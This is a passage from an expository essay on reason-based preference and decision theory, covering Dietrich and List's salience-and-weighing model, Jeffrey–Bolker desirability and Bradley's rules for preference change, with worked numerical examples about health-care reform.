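The theorem requires the possible states to be closed under subsets, meaning that if M is a possible state, so is every subset of M. This is more demanding than closure under intersection. If a shopper always has price in mind, her possible states can be closed under intersection, but they are not closed under subsets because they all include price. The proof uses the condition to remove the properties that two alternatives share. If x and y share some salient properties, we move to the state without those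 properties. By Axiom 3, the agent's preference between x and y stays the same, so it depends only on the properties in which they differ.

Axiom 3 would have excluded the car buyer even without any extra cars. The Hummer and the Beetle are both fast, so she must still prefer the Hummer when F becomes salient alongside B and E. In the same way, she must still prefer the Beetle to the Hybrid and the Hybrid to the Hummer, so her preferences would form a cycle within a single state. In Dietrich and List's example, she avoids this by ranking all three cars equally when all three properties are salient, which Axiom 3 forbids.

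A similar idea appears in von Wright's 1963 logic of preference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025), he held that someone who prefers p to q must prefer p with r to q with r, and p without r to q without r, for any r that is not part of the comparison. Dietrich and List defend only Axiom 2 as a general principle.

### Additive weights

The simplest separable agents give each property P a numerical weight w(P), which is positive if P makes an alternative better and negative if P makes it worse. Such an agent weakly prefers x to y in state M exactly when the total weight of the properties in M(x) is at least that of the properties in M(y).

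Dietrich and List's example concerns health care. The two possible reasons are that care is available to everyone, with weight 2, and that care is cheap for me, with weight 1. When both are salient, a policy that provides both gets a score of 3, care for everyone that is expensive for me scores 2, care that is cheap for me but not available to everyone scores 1, and a policy that provides neither scores 0. When only my own costs are salient, the two policies that give me cheap care score 1 and the other two score 0, so I prefer either of the first two to either of the others. Weights of 10 and 1 would give the same preferences.

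Additive weights always produce a separable weighing relation, because a shared property adds the same amount to both sides. One might expect every separable relation to come from some set of weights, but this isn't so. Imagine someone looking for a flat who starts with these weights: balcony 1, parking 2, garden 5, quiet 6, central 10. Four comparisons then come out level:

- quiet, against balcony and garden (6 each)
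- parking and garden, against balcony and quiet (7 each)
- balcony and central, against garden and quiet (11 each)
- balcony, garden and quiet, against parking and central (12 each)

If she now breaks all four ties in favour of the second option, and does the same whenever both flats have some further property in common, her ranking is still transitive and separable, but no weights can reproduce it. If some weights could, the second total would be higher than the first in each of the four comparisons, so the four second totals would add up to more than the four first totals. But each property occurs equally often on the two sides, so the sums must be equal.

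### Holists and atomists

Additive weighing fits a familiar picture of deliberation, in which a reason counts for or against an option to some degree and other reasons may outweigh it. Philosophers call such reasons pro tanto. Without separability, we can't assume that a reason counts for or against an option independently of the option's other properties. If someone wants unhealthy cakes to be sweet and healthy ones to be unsweetened, we can't say whether sweetness counts in favour of a cake until we know whether the cake is healthy.

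Dietrich and List slightly overstate the role of separability when they say that only with it does a reason unambiguously count for or against an alternative. A hotel guest may always be glad of a pool and always glad of a fireplace, but care more about the pool unless there is snow. Her weighing relation isn't separable, since snow at both hotels reverses her ranking of pool and fireplace, but each still counts in a hotel's favour wherever it occurs.

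Philosophers who deny separability are often called holists or particularists, and those who affirm it are often called atomists or generalists. They usually argue about normative reasons, which bear on what an agent ought to prefer, but the same question applies to the reasons that actually motivate her.

If you break a promise to meet a friend for lunch because you have to drive a neighbour to hospital, the promise still seems to count for something, which is why you owe your friend an explanation. An atomist would say that the promise has its usual weight and that the neighbour's need weighs more. A holist might point to a promise to help with a burglary, since it's hard to believe that this promise counts even slightly in favour of helping. The atomist can answer that the reason is that you promised to do something permissible, not simply that you promised, and that this reason always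 has the same weight.

In Dietrich and List's model, that answer amounts to changing the list of properties. Suppose the cake buyer's list includes "sweet and healthy" as a separate property, salient whenever sweetness and health both are. Give sweetness a weight of 1, health 3 and the new property −2. The sweet healthy cake then scores 2, the unsweetened healthy cake 3, the sweet unhealthy cake 1 and the unsweetened unhealthy cake 0. Separability ruled out these preferences when the list contained only sweetness and health. If every conjunction of properties can go on the list, additive weights can reproduce any transitive ranking of combinations. So holists and atomists need to settle what counts as a single reason before they have anything to disagree about.

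### Priorities and utility scales

Logicians have developed other models that derive preferences from reasons. In *Optimality, Belief and Preference*, De Jongh and Liu (2006) adapt optimality theory from linguistics, in which strictly ranked constraints determine the best form of an utterance. Their example is Alice, who is buying a house and cares about cost, quality and neighbourhood, strictly in that order. To compare two houses, she finds the first criterion on which they differ and prefers the house that meets it. If both houses are within her budget and both are of poor quality, she prefers the one in the nicer neighbourhood.

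Dietrich and List point out that this is a special case of their model, with a single motivational state in which everything relevant is salient. It is also a special case of additive weighing, because weights of 4, 2 and 1 give Alice's ranking. Each weight is greater than all the later ones combined, so no number of lesser advantages can make up for a greater one. Alice would take a run-down house on a bad street over an excellent one slightly above her budget. If her weights were 4, 3 and 2, quality and neighbourhood together would outweigh cost, and no priority order could represent that.

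The two models also explain changes in preference differently. In de Jongh and Liu's variation, Alice wins a million dollars and begins to put quality first, which they describe as a reordering of her priorities. Dietrich and List keep the weighing relation fixed, so if cost and quality were salient both before and after the win, they cannot represent the switch as a change in salience. They could reply that each of Alice's alternatives, fully described, includes the money she would have left as well as the house, and that a house that would once have ruined her no longer would. This seems the better description of a lottery win, but it wouldn't help with someone whose priorities changed while her circumstances stayed the same.

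Agents may also have to apply their priorities with incomplete information. De Jongh and Liu imagine buyers who know that the first house is cheap but not what the second costs. Alice chooses the first straight away. Bob has no preference until he learns the second one's cost. Carol waits too, but if she learns that the first house is better in quality and neighbourhood, she prefers it without knowing what the second costs, because she would rank the first higher whether the second is cheap or expensive.

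Osherson and Weinstein (2012), in *Preference Based on Reasons*, treat a reason as a scale instead of a yes-or-no property. Someone deciding whether to install a fire alarm imagines her home with one and without one, otherwise much as it is now. She compares the two situations on one scale for safety, another for money, and a third that takes both into account. They leave open how the third scale depends on the other two, which can change which option she prefers. Suppose the home with the alarm scores 9 for safety and 1 for money, and the home without it scores 3 and 5. If she averages the scores, she prefers the alarm, by 5 to 4. If she judges each situation by its lower score, she prefers no alarm, by 3 to 1.

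Their logic therefore contains a preference for each set of reasons the agent might have in mind, much like Dietrich and List's family of preference orders. But in its basic form it has no counterpart to Axiom 2, so the combined scale could favour the home without the alarm even if both single scales favoured the home with it. Osherson and Weinstein remark that people seem largely unable to tell by introspection how they combine reasons, and in *Deontic modality based on preference* (2014) they set the problem aside and use one scale for value all things considered.

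In return, their logic can express attitudes towards reasons themselves. For instance, because low-powered cars are cheap, it may be in your financial interest that a low-powered car is also the safer choice for you. Dietrich and List's weighing relation ranks combinations of properties of the alternatives, and it has no obvious way to represent such an attitude.

### How much each description requires

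The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that AI systems that make decisions often need a concise representation of preferences. The models differ greatly in how concise they are. An agent who responds to 10 yes-or-no properties can have up to 1,024 motivational states, each with its own preference order. A weighing relation replaces all these orders with one ranking, but that ranking may still have to cover 1,024 combinations of properties. Additive weights require only 10 numbers, one for each property.

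A compromise is to keep one number for each property and add one for each pair of properties, which counts only when both are present, like the −2 for cakes that are sweet and healthy. n properties form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so this takes n + n(n − 1)/2 numbers.

| Yes-or-no properties | Combinations to rank, at most | Additive weights | Weights with pairwise interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 | 55 |
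| 20 | 1,048,576 | 20 | 210 |

Someone who scored one combination every ten seconds would finish the combinations of 10 properties in under three hours, but 20 properties would take about four months without sleep. A priority order needs even less information than additive weights, only a list of the properties in order of importance. Osherson and Weinstein's logic is at the other extreme. With 10 reasons, it can have a separate scale for each of 1,023 sets of reasons, and each scale scores every situation the agent can imagine.

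The shorter descriptions are useful only if they are roughly true of the agent. Numbers assigned to pairs of properties can represent someone who dislikes sweetness in healthy cakes, but not someone who is indifferent to sweetness except in cakes that are both healthy and expensive. The second preference requires a number for a combination of three properties, and 20 properties form 1,140 such combinations.

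### Different reasons or different weights

Two people who have shared all their information may still prefer different things. Standard decision theory can then offer them only a way to combine their preferences into a compromise. In Dietrich and List's model, they must disagree because they differ in which reasons are salient to them, how they weigh those reasons, or both.

Suppose Anna prefers expensive care for everyone to care that is cheap for her but leaves others out, while Ben prefers care that is cheap for him even if it leaves others out. Ben may have the same weights as Anna, 2 for covering everyone and 1 for his own costs, but not be responding to whether others get care. Or he may respond to both considerations and give his own costs more weight. To tell which, we could ask him to compare two policies that both give him cheap care, only one of which covers everyone. If he responds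 only to his own costs, he will be indifferent. If he responds to both considerations, he will prefer the policy that covers everyone. But the question itself may draw his attention to the people left out.

Some disputes between moral theories are about which properties are relevant. One person ranks societies by how well the worst-off do, and another by how well the best-off do. Dietrich and List observe that the two can have the same weighing relation, on which more is better, and differ only in whose share they consider.

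People who differ over reasons can discuss which considerations ought to count, and agreeing on that may resolve their disagreement. Dietrich and List are less sure about differences in weights, and leave open whether deliberation can change a weighing relation. Much of moral philosophy, they note, consists of arguments about how important different reasons are, and those arguments presumably persuade some people.

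Dietrich and List count a preference as justified if the agent responds to the right reasons and weighs them acceptably, so an agent can go wrong in either respect. A preference is merely justifiable if acceptable reasons and weights would lead to it but the agent reached it in another way. People can therefore defend a choice afterwards with good reasons that played no part in it.

A policy maker prefers an invasion because it will keep oil cheap, and isn't moved by the fact that it means war. If we grant that cheap oil is also a legitimate consideration, his weighing relation may be perfectly good, in which case he will change his mind once the war becomes salient to him. A colleague may respond to both considerations and still prefer the invasion because he gives too much weight to oil. Reminding him of the war won't correct that.

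## From weights on properties to the desirability of propositions

The policy maker choosing between an invasion and an investment in renewable energy can't be sure that the invasion would secure the oil or that the investment would succeed. Dietrich and List therefore extend their model from alternatives to prospects. A prospect assigns probabilities, which add up to 1, to finitely many alternatives. A sure prospect assigns probability 1 to a single alternative.

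They assume that in each motivational state M the agent ranks prospects by the expectation of some utility function on the alternatives. They don't derive this from anything more basic, so anyone who rejects expected utility theory will reject the extension too. Two axioms then connect the utility functions of different states.

Axiom 1*. If two sure prospects have the same salient properties, the agent is indifferent between them.

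Axiom 2*. If more properties become salient, and two prospects both give every new property probability zero, then the agent's preference between the prospects does not change.

Axiom 1* is the same as Axiom 1, but Axiom 2* is stronger than Axiom 2. Take the agent who gives care for everyone a weight of 2 and cheap care for herself a weight of 1. Suppose she is indifferent between the certainty of expensive care for everyone and an even chance of either both advantages or only cheap care for herself. The gamble is worth (3 + 1)/2 = 2. Now suppose short waiting times become salient, though none of these policies offers them. Axiom 2 requires her only to keep ranking the policies themselves in the same order. Axiom 2* also requires her to stay indifferent between the certainty and the gamble, so thinking about waiting times must not make her more cautious.

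### The weighing function

In state M, each prospect p yields a probability distribution p_M over combinations of properties. The probability p_M(S) is the total probability of the alternatives whose salient properties are exactly those in S. By Theorem 1*, if the possible states are closed under intersection, the agent satisfies Axioms 1* and 2* if and only if some weighing relation ≥ over such distributions generates her preferences, so that p ≽ q in state M exactly when p_M ≥ q_M.

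Theorem 2* adds numbers. Suppose that the possible reasons are weakly independent and that any two possible states fit inside a larger one. Then the agent satisfies both axioms if and only if there is a weighing function W, which gives each combination of properties a number, such that in every state she ranks prospects by expected weight. Her utility function in state M is

u_M(x) = W(M(x)).

We can't drop weak independence, because the buyer with only three cars to choose from can satisfy both starred axioms even though no numbers can represent her circular weighing relation.

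Dietrich and List omit the proofs of the starred theorems. But if all the possible reasons can be salient together, we can construct W much as we constructed the transitive weighing relation. Let W(S) be the agent's utility, in that full state, for the alternative that has exactly the properties in S. The earlier argument, with the starred axioms in place of Axioms 1 and 2, then shows that W also gives suitable utilities in every smaller state.

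W is unique up to positive affine transformations, at least for the combinations needed to generate her preferences. We can only multiply every weight by the same positive number and add the same constant to each. When the agent was certain what each policy would bring, weights of 10 and 1 gave the same preferences as 2 and 1. Now suppose she can have either cheap care for herself alone, for certain, or a 40% chance of expensive care for everyone and otherwise neither advantage. With weights of 2 and 1, the gamble is worth 0.8 and the cheap care is worth 1, so she takes the cheap care. With weights of 10 and 1, the gamble is worth 4, so she takes it.

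Additive weights also become a stronger assumption. Suppose W is 2.2 for both advantages, 2 for care for everyone alone, 1 for cheap care alone and 0 for neither. This agent ranks the four policies in the same order as an agent with additive weights of 3, 2, 1 and 0. But an agent with additive weights must be indifferent between a gamble with equal chances of both advantages and neither, and a gamble with equal chances of each advantage alone. This agent values the first gamble at 1.1 and the second at 1.5, so it prefers the second.

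### From prospects to propositions

What people hope for or fear is often a proposition, for instance that a reform will pass. Together with the agent's beliefs, a proposition determines a prospect, namely the probabilities she gives the alternatives on the supposition that it is true. Dietrich and List do not connect their weighing function with Jeffrey's desirabilities, but we can combine the two theories. For any proposition A with positive probability, let

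V_M(A) = Σ P(S | A) W(S),

where the sum runs over the combinations S of properties in M, and P(S | A) is the probability, given A, that S contains exactly the salient properties that obtain. In each motivational state, this V_M satisfies Jeffrey's averaging rule.

Let R be the proposition that a health-care reform passes. The agent has the following beliefs about what will happen if it does and if it doesn't.

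| Combination | Weight | Probability given R | Probability given not-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available to everyone and cheap for her | 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Available only | 2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Cheap only | 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

If both properties are salient, then

V(R) = 0.2 × 3 + 0.6 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.9,

V(not-R) = 0.1 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.1,

and she hopes that the reform passes. Now suppose only her own costs are salient. The four combinations reduce to two, {cheap} with weight 1 and ∅ with weight 0. The probability of cheap care is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 if the reform passes and 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 if it fails, and these are also the desirabilities of R and not-R. She now hopes that the reform fails, although she has not changed any of her beliefs and W is the same as before.

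New information could also have reversed her preference. Suppose both properties stay salient, but she reads an analysis that changes the probabilities given R to 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5. The desirability of R then falls to 0.9, below the 1.1 for not-R. We could not tell from her attitude to the reform which of the two changes had occurred, but we could tell from her attitude to the fully described policies. After reading the analysis, she still prefers expensive care for everyone to cheap care for herself alone, whereas after the change in salience she prefers the cheap care.

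The formula can also represent the reasons that, as Schwarz pointed out, are missing from Dietrich and List's model. Rain, for example, affects the desirability of carrying an umbrella through P, by making it more likely that the umbrella will be what keeps you dry.

To follow Jeffrey and give the tautology a desirability of zero, we subtract its current desirability from that of every proposition. If R has probability 0.5 and both properties are salient, the tautology's desirability is 0.5 × 1.9 + 0.5 × 1.1 = 1.5. After the subtraction, R has a desirability of 0.4 and not-R has a desirability of −0.4. If R had probability 0.8, we would subtract 1.74 and get 0.16 and −0.64, because the agent would already expect the good news.

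When only costs are salient and R has probability 0.5, the amount to subtract is 0.5. The combination with no salient properties then has a desirability of −0.5, compared with −1.5 when both properties are salient. Jeffrey's convention therefore gives the same combination different numbers in different states, even though W has not changed. It is simpler to keep W fixed and let the tautology's desirability vary.

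### Good news and good decisions

If a proposition describes the agent's own action, its desirability as news may be a poor guide to what she should do. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, imagines someone deciding, purely out of self-interest, whether to join a union. She will get any benefits the union wins whether or not she joins, and staying out saves her the dues. But she is much like other people, so her joining is evidence that many others will join. "I join" can therefore be more desirable than "I don't join", even though joining would cost her money and gain her nothing.

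Broome concludes that the Jeffrey–Bolker theory works better as a theory of valuation than as a theory of decision. The weighing function W can be used in either kind of theory. For decisions, a causal decision theorist can keep W and replace P(S | A) with the probability S would have if the agent brought A about. This fits Joyce's (1999) view, in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, that evidential and causal decision theorists agree about value but disagree about the epistemic perspective from which to evaluate actions.

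### What the salient properties have to capture

We derive the formula for V_M(A) in two steps. First, by the averaging rule, the desirability of A is the sum of P(S | A)V(A and S) over all the combinations S that are possible given A. Second, we replace V(A and S) with W(S), which assumes that once the salient properties are fixed, the agent doesn't care whether A is true.

This assumption can fail. Suppose the reform is her party's main policy and she wants the party to succeed. She would then prefer the reform with expensive care for everyone to the same care without the reform, but the formula assigns the two the same desirability.

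We can adapt a test for such cases from Samet and Schmeidler's *Desirability relations in Savage's model of decision making* (2022). They divide the possible states of the world into finitely many "consequence events" and define an event's desirability as expected utility given that event. In their example, Eve has submitted a paper to a journal and cares only whether the journal accepts it, rejects it or asks for a revision. She may hope that Alice rather than Bob handles the paper, because Alice is more likely to accept it. But once the journal has accepted the paper, she doesn't care who handled it. One of their axioms requires a consequence event to be exactly as desirable as any part of it that the agent doesn't treat as negligible.

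The formula works only if each combination of salient properties meets the same condition. "Available but not cheap" must be as desirable as "available but not cheap, and the reform passed". If it isn't, we have left something out of M, in this case the success of her party.

Samet and Schmeidler point out that this condition also lets us work out what counts as a consequence for an agent from her desirabilities, instead of guessing in advance, as Savage has to. Roughly, consequences are the largest events that are as desirable as each of their parts. But this method won't always recover the agent's properties. If two combinations of properties have the same weight, the event that one or the other obtains is also as desirable as each of its parts, so the two combinations will count as a single consequence.

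A more serious difficulty is that the weight of a property may depend on beliefs. Broome discusses Savage's example of a refreshing swim with friends. How much you want the swim depends on how likely you think you are to get cramp, and how bad cramp would be depends on how likely you think it is to make you drown. Similarly, our agent may want cheap care because she expects to spend the savings on her children's education. If she learns that tuition will be free, the weight of cheap care may fall, even if the same properties remain salient.

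To keep W independent of her beliefs, we would have to replace cheapness with whatever she wants the money for, and perhaps replace that too. Broome considers this a strong objection to separating outcomes from uncertain prospects, but not a conclusive one, because complete possible worlds might serve as outcomes. But a list of properties that has to describe whole worlds is no longer a concise description of what the agent values. In practice, we may have to settle for a W that is stable only as long as certain background beliefs are.

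### Propositions without smallest parts

Dietrich and List begin with individual alternatives, whereas Bolker's *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (1967) gives a representation theorem for Jeffrey's theory. As Broome explains, this theorem requires the propositions to form an atomless algebra. Every proposition except the contradiction can then be made more specific without becoming contradictory, so none picks out a single possible world.

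Bolker needs this condition because he derives probabilities from preferences. If two incompatible propositions are equally desirable, he can test whether they are equally probable by combining each with a third that is incompatible with both and either better or worse. The first two are equally probable if "the first or the third" is as desirable as "the second or the third". These comparisons can measure probabilities precisely only if there are enough small propositions to compare.

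The formula for V_M(A) takes the probabilities as given, and the averaging rule applies to any finite division of a proposition. We can therefore treat "expensive care for everyone" as a proposition that can be divided without end, for example by the results of coin tosses. If the agent doesn't care about the coins, every part has the same desirability as the whole. Four combinations of properties are then enough to calculate the desirability of any proposition, however finely we could divide each combination.

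The Jeffrey–Bolker theory does not guarantee that any propositions play the role of outcomes, with a utility that doesn't depend on probabilities, and in that sense Broome is right to say that it has none. But nothing in an atomless algebra excludes a proposition whose parts are all equally desirable, and the average desirability of those parts is the same whatever their probabilities. Joyce also makes the condition easier to accept by requiring only extendibility. The agent's actual preferences need not cover so many propositions, provided that she could coherently extend them to do so.

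### How far preferences fix the weights

If all we know is how an agent ranks propositions, we generally can't recover a unique W. Bolker's uniqueness theorem describes the problem exactly. Set the tautology at zero, and suppose that P and V represent the agent's preferences. Then so do

P′(A) = P(A)(1 + cV(A)) and V′(A) = aV(A) / (1 + cV(A)),

for any positive a and any c that keeps 1 + cV(A) positive for every proposition. If c is not zero, the probabilities change as well as the desirabilities.

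Suppose again that R has probability 0.5 and that both properties are salient. The first pair of columns below gives the agent's original probabilities and weights. The other two pairs come from setting c to 0.4 and −0.4, with the weights rescaled so that "neither" has weight zero.

| Combination | P | W | P, c = 0.4 | W, c = 0.4 | P, c = −0.4 | W, c = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Available and cheap | 0.15 | 3 | 0.24 | 9 | 0.06 | 9 |
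| Available only | 0.35 | 2 | 0.42 | 8 | 0.28 | 3 |
| Cheap only | 0.35 | 1 | 0.28 | 6 | 0.42 | 1 |
| Neither | 0.15 | 0 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.24 | 0 |

All three descriptions yield the same ranking of propositions, including more specific ones, provided that we multiply the probability of every part of a combination by the same factor. For example, on each description the agent is indifferent between learning that she will get exactly one of the advantages and learning that she will get both or neither. Both pieces of news have desirability 1.5 on the first description, 7.2 on the second and 1.8 on the third.

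The order of the combinations is the same in every description, so we can still recover how she ranks them. But the weights are additive only in the first. In the second, each advantage adds less if she already has the other, and in the third it adds more. We can't tell from her ranking of propositions in this state which description is true of her.

Dietrich and List avoid this problem because their agent ranks prospects with any probabilities. We could ask her to choose between the certainty of cheap care for herself alone and a gamble with equal chances of expensive care for everyone and care with neither advantage. On the first description she is indifferent, on the second she chooses the certainty (6 against 4), and on the third she chooses the gamble (1.5 against 1).

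Broome, following Bolker and Jeffrey, explains that other theories measure utility more precisely because they use preferences over such artificial gambles. These gambles may be causally impossible, like one that brings fine weather tomorrow if a coin lands heads. In the Jeffrey–Bolker theory, the agent considers propositions only with the probabilities she actually gives them. Jeffrey considers this the theory's main advantage, but it leaves us with less evidence about W.

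One remedy is to include conditionals among the things the agent ranks. Bradley (2006), in *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory*, proves that preferences over a sufficiently rich set of conditionals determine P uniquely and V up to a choice of scale. We could ask the agent to compare "both advantages if the reform passes and neither if it fails" with "neither if it passes and both if it fails". She will be indifferent if she gives the reform a probability of 0.5, as in the first description. In the second description the probability is 0.58, so she would prefer to have both advantages if the reform passes. In the third it is 0.42, so she would prefer to have them if it fails. Savage's acts are conditionals of this kind, so the agent may again have to consider arrangements that nobody could offer her.

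Joyce instead adds a ranking of propositions by likelihood. He thinks we shouldn't try to reduce the laws of rational belief to laws of rational desire, so he sees no need to derive probabilities from preferences alone. In our example, we would only need to ask the agent whether she thinks she is more likely to get both advantages or neither. On the first description, the two outcomes are equally likely. On the second, she is four times as likely to get both as neither, and on the third, four times as likely to get neither as both.

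Preferences over propositions are enough by themselves in one case, when desirabilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit. Any c other than zero would then make 1 + cV(A) negative for some proposition. This case can't arise with a finite list of properties, because the desirability of every proposition lies between the lowest and the highest weight.

However, if the agent's beliefs stay the same when her motivational state changes, her preferences in a second state can provide the missing evidence. When only her own costs are salient, she ranks propositions by how likely they make cheap care. On the first description, the probability of cheap care is 0.5 given that she gets both advantages or neither, and also 0.5 given that she gets exactly one, so she is indifferent between the two propositions. On the second description the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.4, and on the third they are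 0.2 and 0.6. The three descriptions therefore imply different preferences in this state, although they implied the same preferences when both properties were salient.

More generally, a change in P that preserves her preferences in one state must multiply probabilities by factors that depend on the desirabilities in that state. The same factors will work in another state only if the desirabilities there are proportional to those in the first, when the tautology is set to zero in both. Otherwise c must be zero, and P is unique. But a change in salience might also affect beliefs. Someone who starts to think about her medical bills may come to expect higher ones, and no single P would then fit her preferences in both states.

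## Bradley's basic desires and how desires change

In the health-care example, the agent came to hope that the reform would fail either because her beliefs changed or because she responded to fewer properties. Her weights never changed. But people sometimes come to care more about something they had in mind all along. Bradley's theory allows for this and includes a rule for working out how a change in some desires affects the others.

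### What counts as basic

A basic desire is one we take as given and combine with the agent's beliefs to derive the desirabilities of other propositions. Bradley's terms vary. In his paper on Becker's thesis, he calls such desires "fundamental". In an earlier paper, *The kinematics of belief and desire* (2007), he traces changes in preference to changes in beliefs or "tastes". There he rejects the view that preferences are the mechanical output of "intrinsic desires" plus information.

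The formulas in the 2007 paper start from a partition, a list of propositions exactly one of which is true, and derive the agent's other attitudes from her attitudes to these. We can choose a different partition for each change we want to describe, so the formulas don't require a permanent class of basic desires, and a desire may be basic in one problem and derived in another. In the reform example, the partition consists of the four combinations of care being available or not and cheap or not, and their weights represent the basic desires. If we wanted to know why the agent values cheap care, we might start instead from her hopes for her children's education and derive its weight from those.

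### Three models of preference change

The models in the paper on Becker's thesis involve three variables: the agent's information, her prior beliefs and her fundamental desires. We can make all three explicit in the reform example by writing

V(A) = Σ P(S | A and E) W(S),

where E is everything she has learned, P gives her prior beliefs and W gives the weights of the combinations S.

| Model | What can change | What stays fixed | Example |
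|---|---|---|---|
| Classical conditioning | Information | Prior beliefs and fundamental desires | She learns that the reform has lost its funding, and already had a view about what that would mean |
| Jeffrey conditioning | Information and prior beliefs | Fundamental desires | She changes her view about what the reform would do |
| Generalised conditioning | All three | None of the three | She comes to give cheap care more weight |

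In classical conditioning, the agent becomes certain of some proposition and adopts the attitudes she already had on the supposition that it was true. Bradley's example is a dinner guest who prefers to bring white wine if there will be fish and red if there will be meat. Once he phones his hosts and learns that they are serving fish, he should prefer white. This assumes that the call affects his preferences only through what he learns from it. Someone who discovers a poisonous snake in the house by standing on it may change in ways that the information alone would not explain.

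Evidence often changes our probabilities without making us certain of anything. Suppose a rumour raises the agent's probability that the reform will pass from 0.5 to 0.8, without changing her view of what would happen if it passed or failed. Jeffrey's rule keeps her conditional probabilities and combines them with the new probabilities of passing and failing. Her probability of cheap care was 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.5, and it is now 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38.

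Conditional probabilities can also change. When someone told Bradley that magpies with young in the nest may dive-bomb intruders, he became more confident that a magpie would attack if it had young, but his confidence that a given magpie had young stayed the same. He calls this kind of revision Adams conditioning, after the philosopher Ernest Adams. Likewise, the analysis that turned our agent against the reform changed the probabilities of the four combinations given that the reform passes, but not the probability that it passes.

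If we set the desirability of the tautology to zero both before and after she reads the analysis, the desirability of the reform falls from 0.4 to −0.1, and the desirability of its failure rises from −0.4 to 0.1. She has learned nothing about what happens if the reform fails, but failure looks better by comparison because her prospects as a whole are now 0.5 worse than she thought.

A change in belief can also affect the desirability of something that has no bearing on how likely the belief is to be true. In another of Bradley's examples, he suffers from hay fever and a friend may serve lunch outside. The friend's choice of where to eat neither affects the pollen nor gives any evidence about it. Suppose eating outside is worth 3 to him if there is little pollen and −3 if there is a lot, while eating inside is worth 0 if there is little and 1 if there is a lot. If the chance of little pollen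 is 25%, eating outside has a desirability of −1.5 and eating inside 0.75. If the chance is 75%, the figures are 1.5 and 0.25, so he hopes to eat outside.

Bradley first suggests that the desirability of eating outside should rise in such a case if he prefers to eat outside when there is little pollen. His derivation instead requires that low pollen increases the advantage of eating outside over eating inside. For someone with additive weights, eating outside would have the same advantage whatever the pollen count, so news about pollen would make no difference.

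None of these changes affects how the agent ranks the propositions in the partition when nothing else about them is in doubt. If she used to prefer expensive care for everyone to cheap care for herself alone, and now prefers the reverse, the first two models can explain the change only by replacing the two combinations with more detailed ones, as Stigler and Becker did with music and heroin. The third model instead lets W itself change.

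### How a change in desire spreads

Let V and P be the agent's desirabilities and probabilities before the change, V′ and P′ those afterwards, and A₁, …, Aₙ the partition. For any proposition X, the rule for desires in generalised conditioning is

V′(X) = Σ [V(X and Aᵢ) + V′(Aᵢ) − V(Aᵢ)] P′(Aᵢ | X).

The rule for beliefs is Jeffrey's. The rule for desires follows from the averaging rule and an assumption about conditional desirability, which Bradley defines, with T for the tautology, as

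V(X | A) = V(X and A) − V(A) + V(T).

If T has value zero, this is the amount that X adds to the value of A. In Bradley's example, news of a picnic with friends on a sunny day is worth more than the separate values of news of the picnic and news of sun added together, because each makes the other better. It is worth as much as news of sun plus news of a picnic given that it will be sunny.

We can derive the rule in three steps:

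1. By the averaging rule, V′(X) is the sum of V′(X and Aᵢ)P′(Aᵢ | X) over the partition.
2. Assume that conditional desirabilities given each Aᵢ do not change. Bradley calls this rigidity. It implies that V(T) stays the same, so X must add as much to Aᵢ as it did before: V′(X and Aᵢ) − V′(Aᵢ) = V(X and Aᵢ) − V(Aᵢ).
3. Solve for V′(X and Aᵢ) and substitute the result into the sum.

If the agent's beliefs haven't changed, the rule simplifies to

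V′(X) = V(X) + Σ P(Aᵢ | X)[V′(Aᵢ) − V(Aᵢ)].

The desirability of X changes by the average change in the desirabilities of the Aᵢ, weighted by how likely each of them is if X is true.

Now suppose that the weight of cheap care rises from 1 to 4, perhaps because the agent has come to value her independence more and doesn't want to rely on her family to pay her medical bills. Care for everyone still has a weight of 2 and she has learned nothing new about the reform. The four combinations now have weights of 6, 2, 4 and 0, so

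V(R) = 0.2 × 6 + 0.6 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.8,

V(not-R) = 0.1 × 6 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.6 × 4 + 0.2 × 0 = 3.2.

She used to hope that the reform would pass, by 1.9 to 1.1, and now hopes that it will fail.

Bradley's rule gives the same result from a partition with only two members, the propositions that care is cheap for her and that it isn't. We first have to adjust the scale, because the rule requires the desirability of the tautology to stay the same, and the new weights raise it from 1.5 to 3 if the reform has a probability of 0.5. The table sets it at zero under both the old and the new weights.

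| Proposition | Before | Probability of cheap care | Change | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care is cheap for her | 0.1 | 1 | +1.5 | 1.6 |
| Care is not cheap for her | −0.1 | 0 | −1.5 | −1.6 |
| The reform passes | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| The reform fails | −0.4 | 0.7 | +0.6 | 0.2 |
| Care is available to everyone | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |

The first two rows are the input, and the others follow from them. For the reform, the change is 0.3 × 1.5 + 0.7 × (−1.5) = −0.6. Care for everyone still has a weight of 2, but it has also become less desirable because the agent thinks it would probably be expensive for her.

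If the weight of cheap care later returns to 1, the rule restores all the old desirabilities. Changes in belief can be reversed in this way only if no member of the partition has fallen to probability zero.

Some agents have not made up their minds. Bradley represents them by a set of pairs of probability and desirability functions. If our agent can't decide whether cheap care deserves a weight of 1 or 4, she has no settled preference about the reform, because she would favour it under the pair with weight 1 and oppose it under the pair with weight 4. Both pairs still rank having both advantages above having only one. If she settles on 4, we drop the pair with weight 1, and she forms a preference against the reform without reversing an earlier one.

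### Changed weights or changed salience

When only her own costs were salient, the agent also hoped the reform would fail. With the tautology at zero, her desirabilities were again −0.2 for the reform and 0.2 for its failure, so we again have to ask her about the combinations themselves to find out what changed. The table includes the effect of the analysis for comparison.

| What changed | Which outcome of the reform does she hope for? | Care for everyone only, or cheap care only? | Both advantages, or cheap care only? |
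|---|---|---|---|
| Her beliefs about the reform | Failure | Care for everyone | Both |
| Only her own costs are salient | Failure | Cheap care | Indifferent |
| Cheap care now has a weight of 4 | Failure | Cheap care | Both |

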